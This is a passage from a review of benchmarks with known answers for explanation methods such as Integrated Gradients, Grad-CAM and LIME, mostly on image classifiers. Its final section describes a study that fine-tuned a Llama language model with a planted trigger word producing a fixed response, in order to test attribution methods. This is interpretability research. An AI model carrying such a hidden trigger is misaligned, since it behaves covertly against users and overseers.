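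The proposals disagree partly because they test different methods. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are tested most often, each in 11 of the 16 proposals. Thirteen of the 32 methods appear in only one proposal. Those methods had only one chance to rank first, so not doing so is weak evidence against them.

The reviewers expected explanations built into a network to beat those calculated afterwards. BagNet did on FunnyBirds, but the built-in method tested on Fresz and others' mosaics did not. The reviewers suggest that the known answer for a mosaic is reliable only if the network is accurate enough.

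The table below compares four common methods in tests described earlier. A dash means that the test did not include the method.

| Test and score | Methods compared | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy on the target | 11 | 3rd | 8th | 11th | – |
| Shapes on varied textures, earth mover's distance | 13 | joint 3rd | joint 3rd | 7th | 12th |
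| FunnyBirds, overall score, VGG16 | 6 | 2nd | – | 1st | 6th |
| FunnyBirds, overall score, vision transformer | 6 | 1st | – | 4th | 6th |
| Bird silhouettes, similarity | 6 | joint 1st | 3rd | – | 6th |
| Bird silhouettes, area under the curve | 6 | 5th | 6th | – | 1st |

Grad-CAM's results vary the most between datasets, and object size probably explains much of this. It came last in CLEVR-XAI, where many targets are small, and did well in BAM, where the objects are large. FunnyBirds also adds up the importance over each part of the bird, so exact outlines matter less. But object size can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM fell from first to fourth on the same birds when the network changed.

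The two rows for silhouettes use the same images, network and maps, so the order of the methods reverses only because the score differs. In BAM, too, the plain gradient did well or badly depending on the score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* that their results on images, time series and tables support a "No Free Lunch Theorem" for explanations, which holds that no method can be best at every task. Their results are compatible with this, but the silhouette results show that rankings can change even when the task stays the same.

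A method's rank also depends on how it is set up and scored. With a black reference input, Integrated Gradients would have come ninth in CLEVR-XAI instead of third. LIME's low rank on FunnyBirds is partly due to the two zeros that Hesse and colleagues gave it. To find out whether rankings on drawn shapes predict rankings on photographs, researchers would have to keep the methods, settings, score and type of network the same and change only the images.

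The reviewers classify eleven of the sixteen proposals as tied to their own dataset. The other five, BlockMNIST and the four based on grids, can use other collections of images. The reviewers count Zhou and colleagues' birds among the eleven, which seems too strict, because anyone can reassign the labels of another collection and add a watermark. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do something like this before they explain a real model. The developers would train a network that is certain to use a known feature, then check whether their chosen explanation method finds it. This avoids much of the uncertainty about drawn shapes, because developers can use the same kind of images and network as in their application.

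### From image classifiers to language models

Most of these tests use convolutional networks. Of the 32 methods in the review, only attention rollout and one version of LRP were designed for transformers, and each appears in a single proposal. FunnyBirds and the shapes on textures in XAI-Units show that results on convolutional networks may not hold for transformers.

Tests with known answers also exist for text. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned beer reviews to two classes, then changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. A network with attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight before combining them, classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly. It could only do this by using the articles, yet they received 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Attention weights were therefore almost useless as an explanation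 of this network.

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues applied the idea to a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a transformer with about one billion parameters, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They also made a second version that responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks. The table gives the share of importance that each method assigned to the trigger word.

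| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both versions, but the differences on the first are small compared with the variation between prompts. In a prompt of 20 words, a uniform map would give the trigger 0.05, about as much as the best methods gave it. The methods may have failed, or the first version's response may have depended on other words too. Deleting the trigger and measuring the drop in the fixed response's probability would help show which explanation is right.

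On the more reliable version, the perfect score for removing one feature at a time is partly a result of the test's design, because the model learned to respond differently to prompts with and without the trigger, and the method makes the same comparison. The low score for Integrated Gradients is more informative. Lee and colleagues point out that the method's straight-line path passes through points between words that don't correspond to any word. A half-brightened photograph is still a picture, so the method's good results on images are little guide to how it will do on text.
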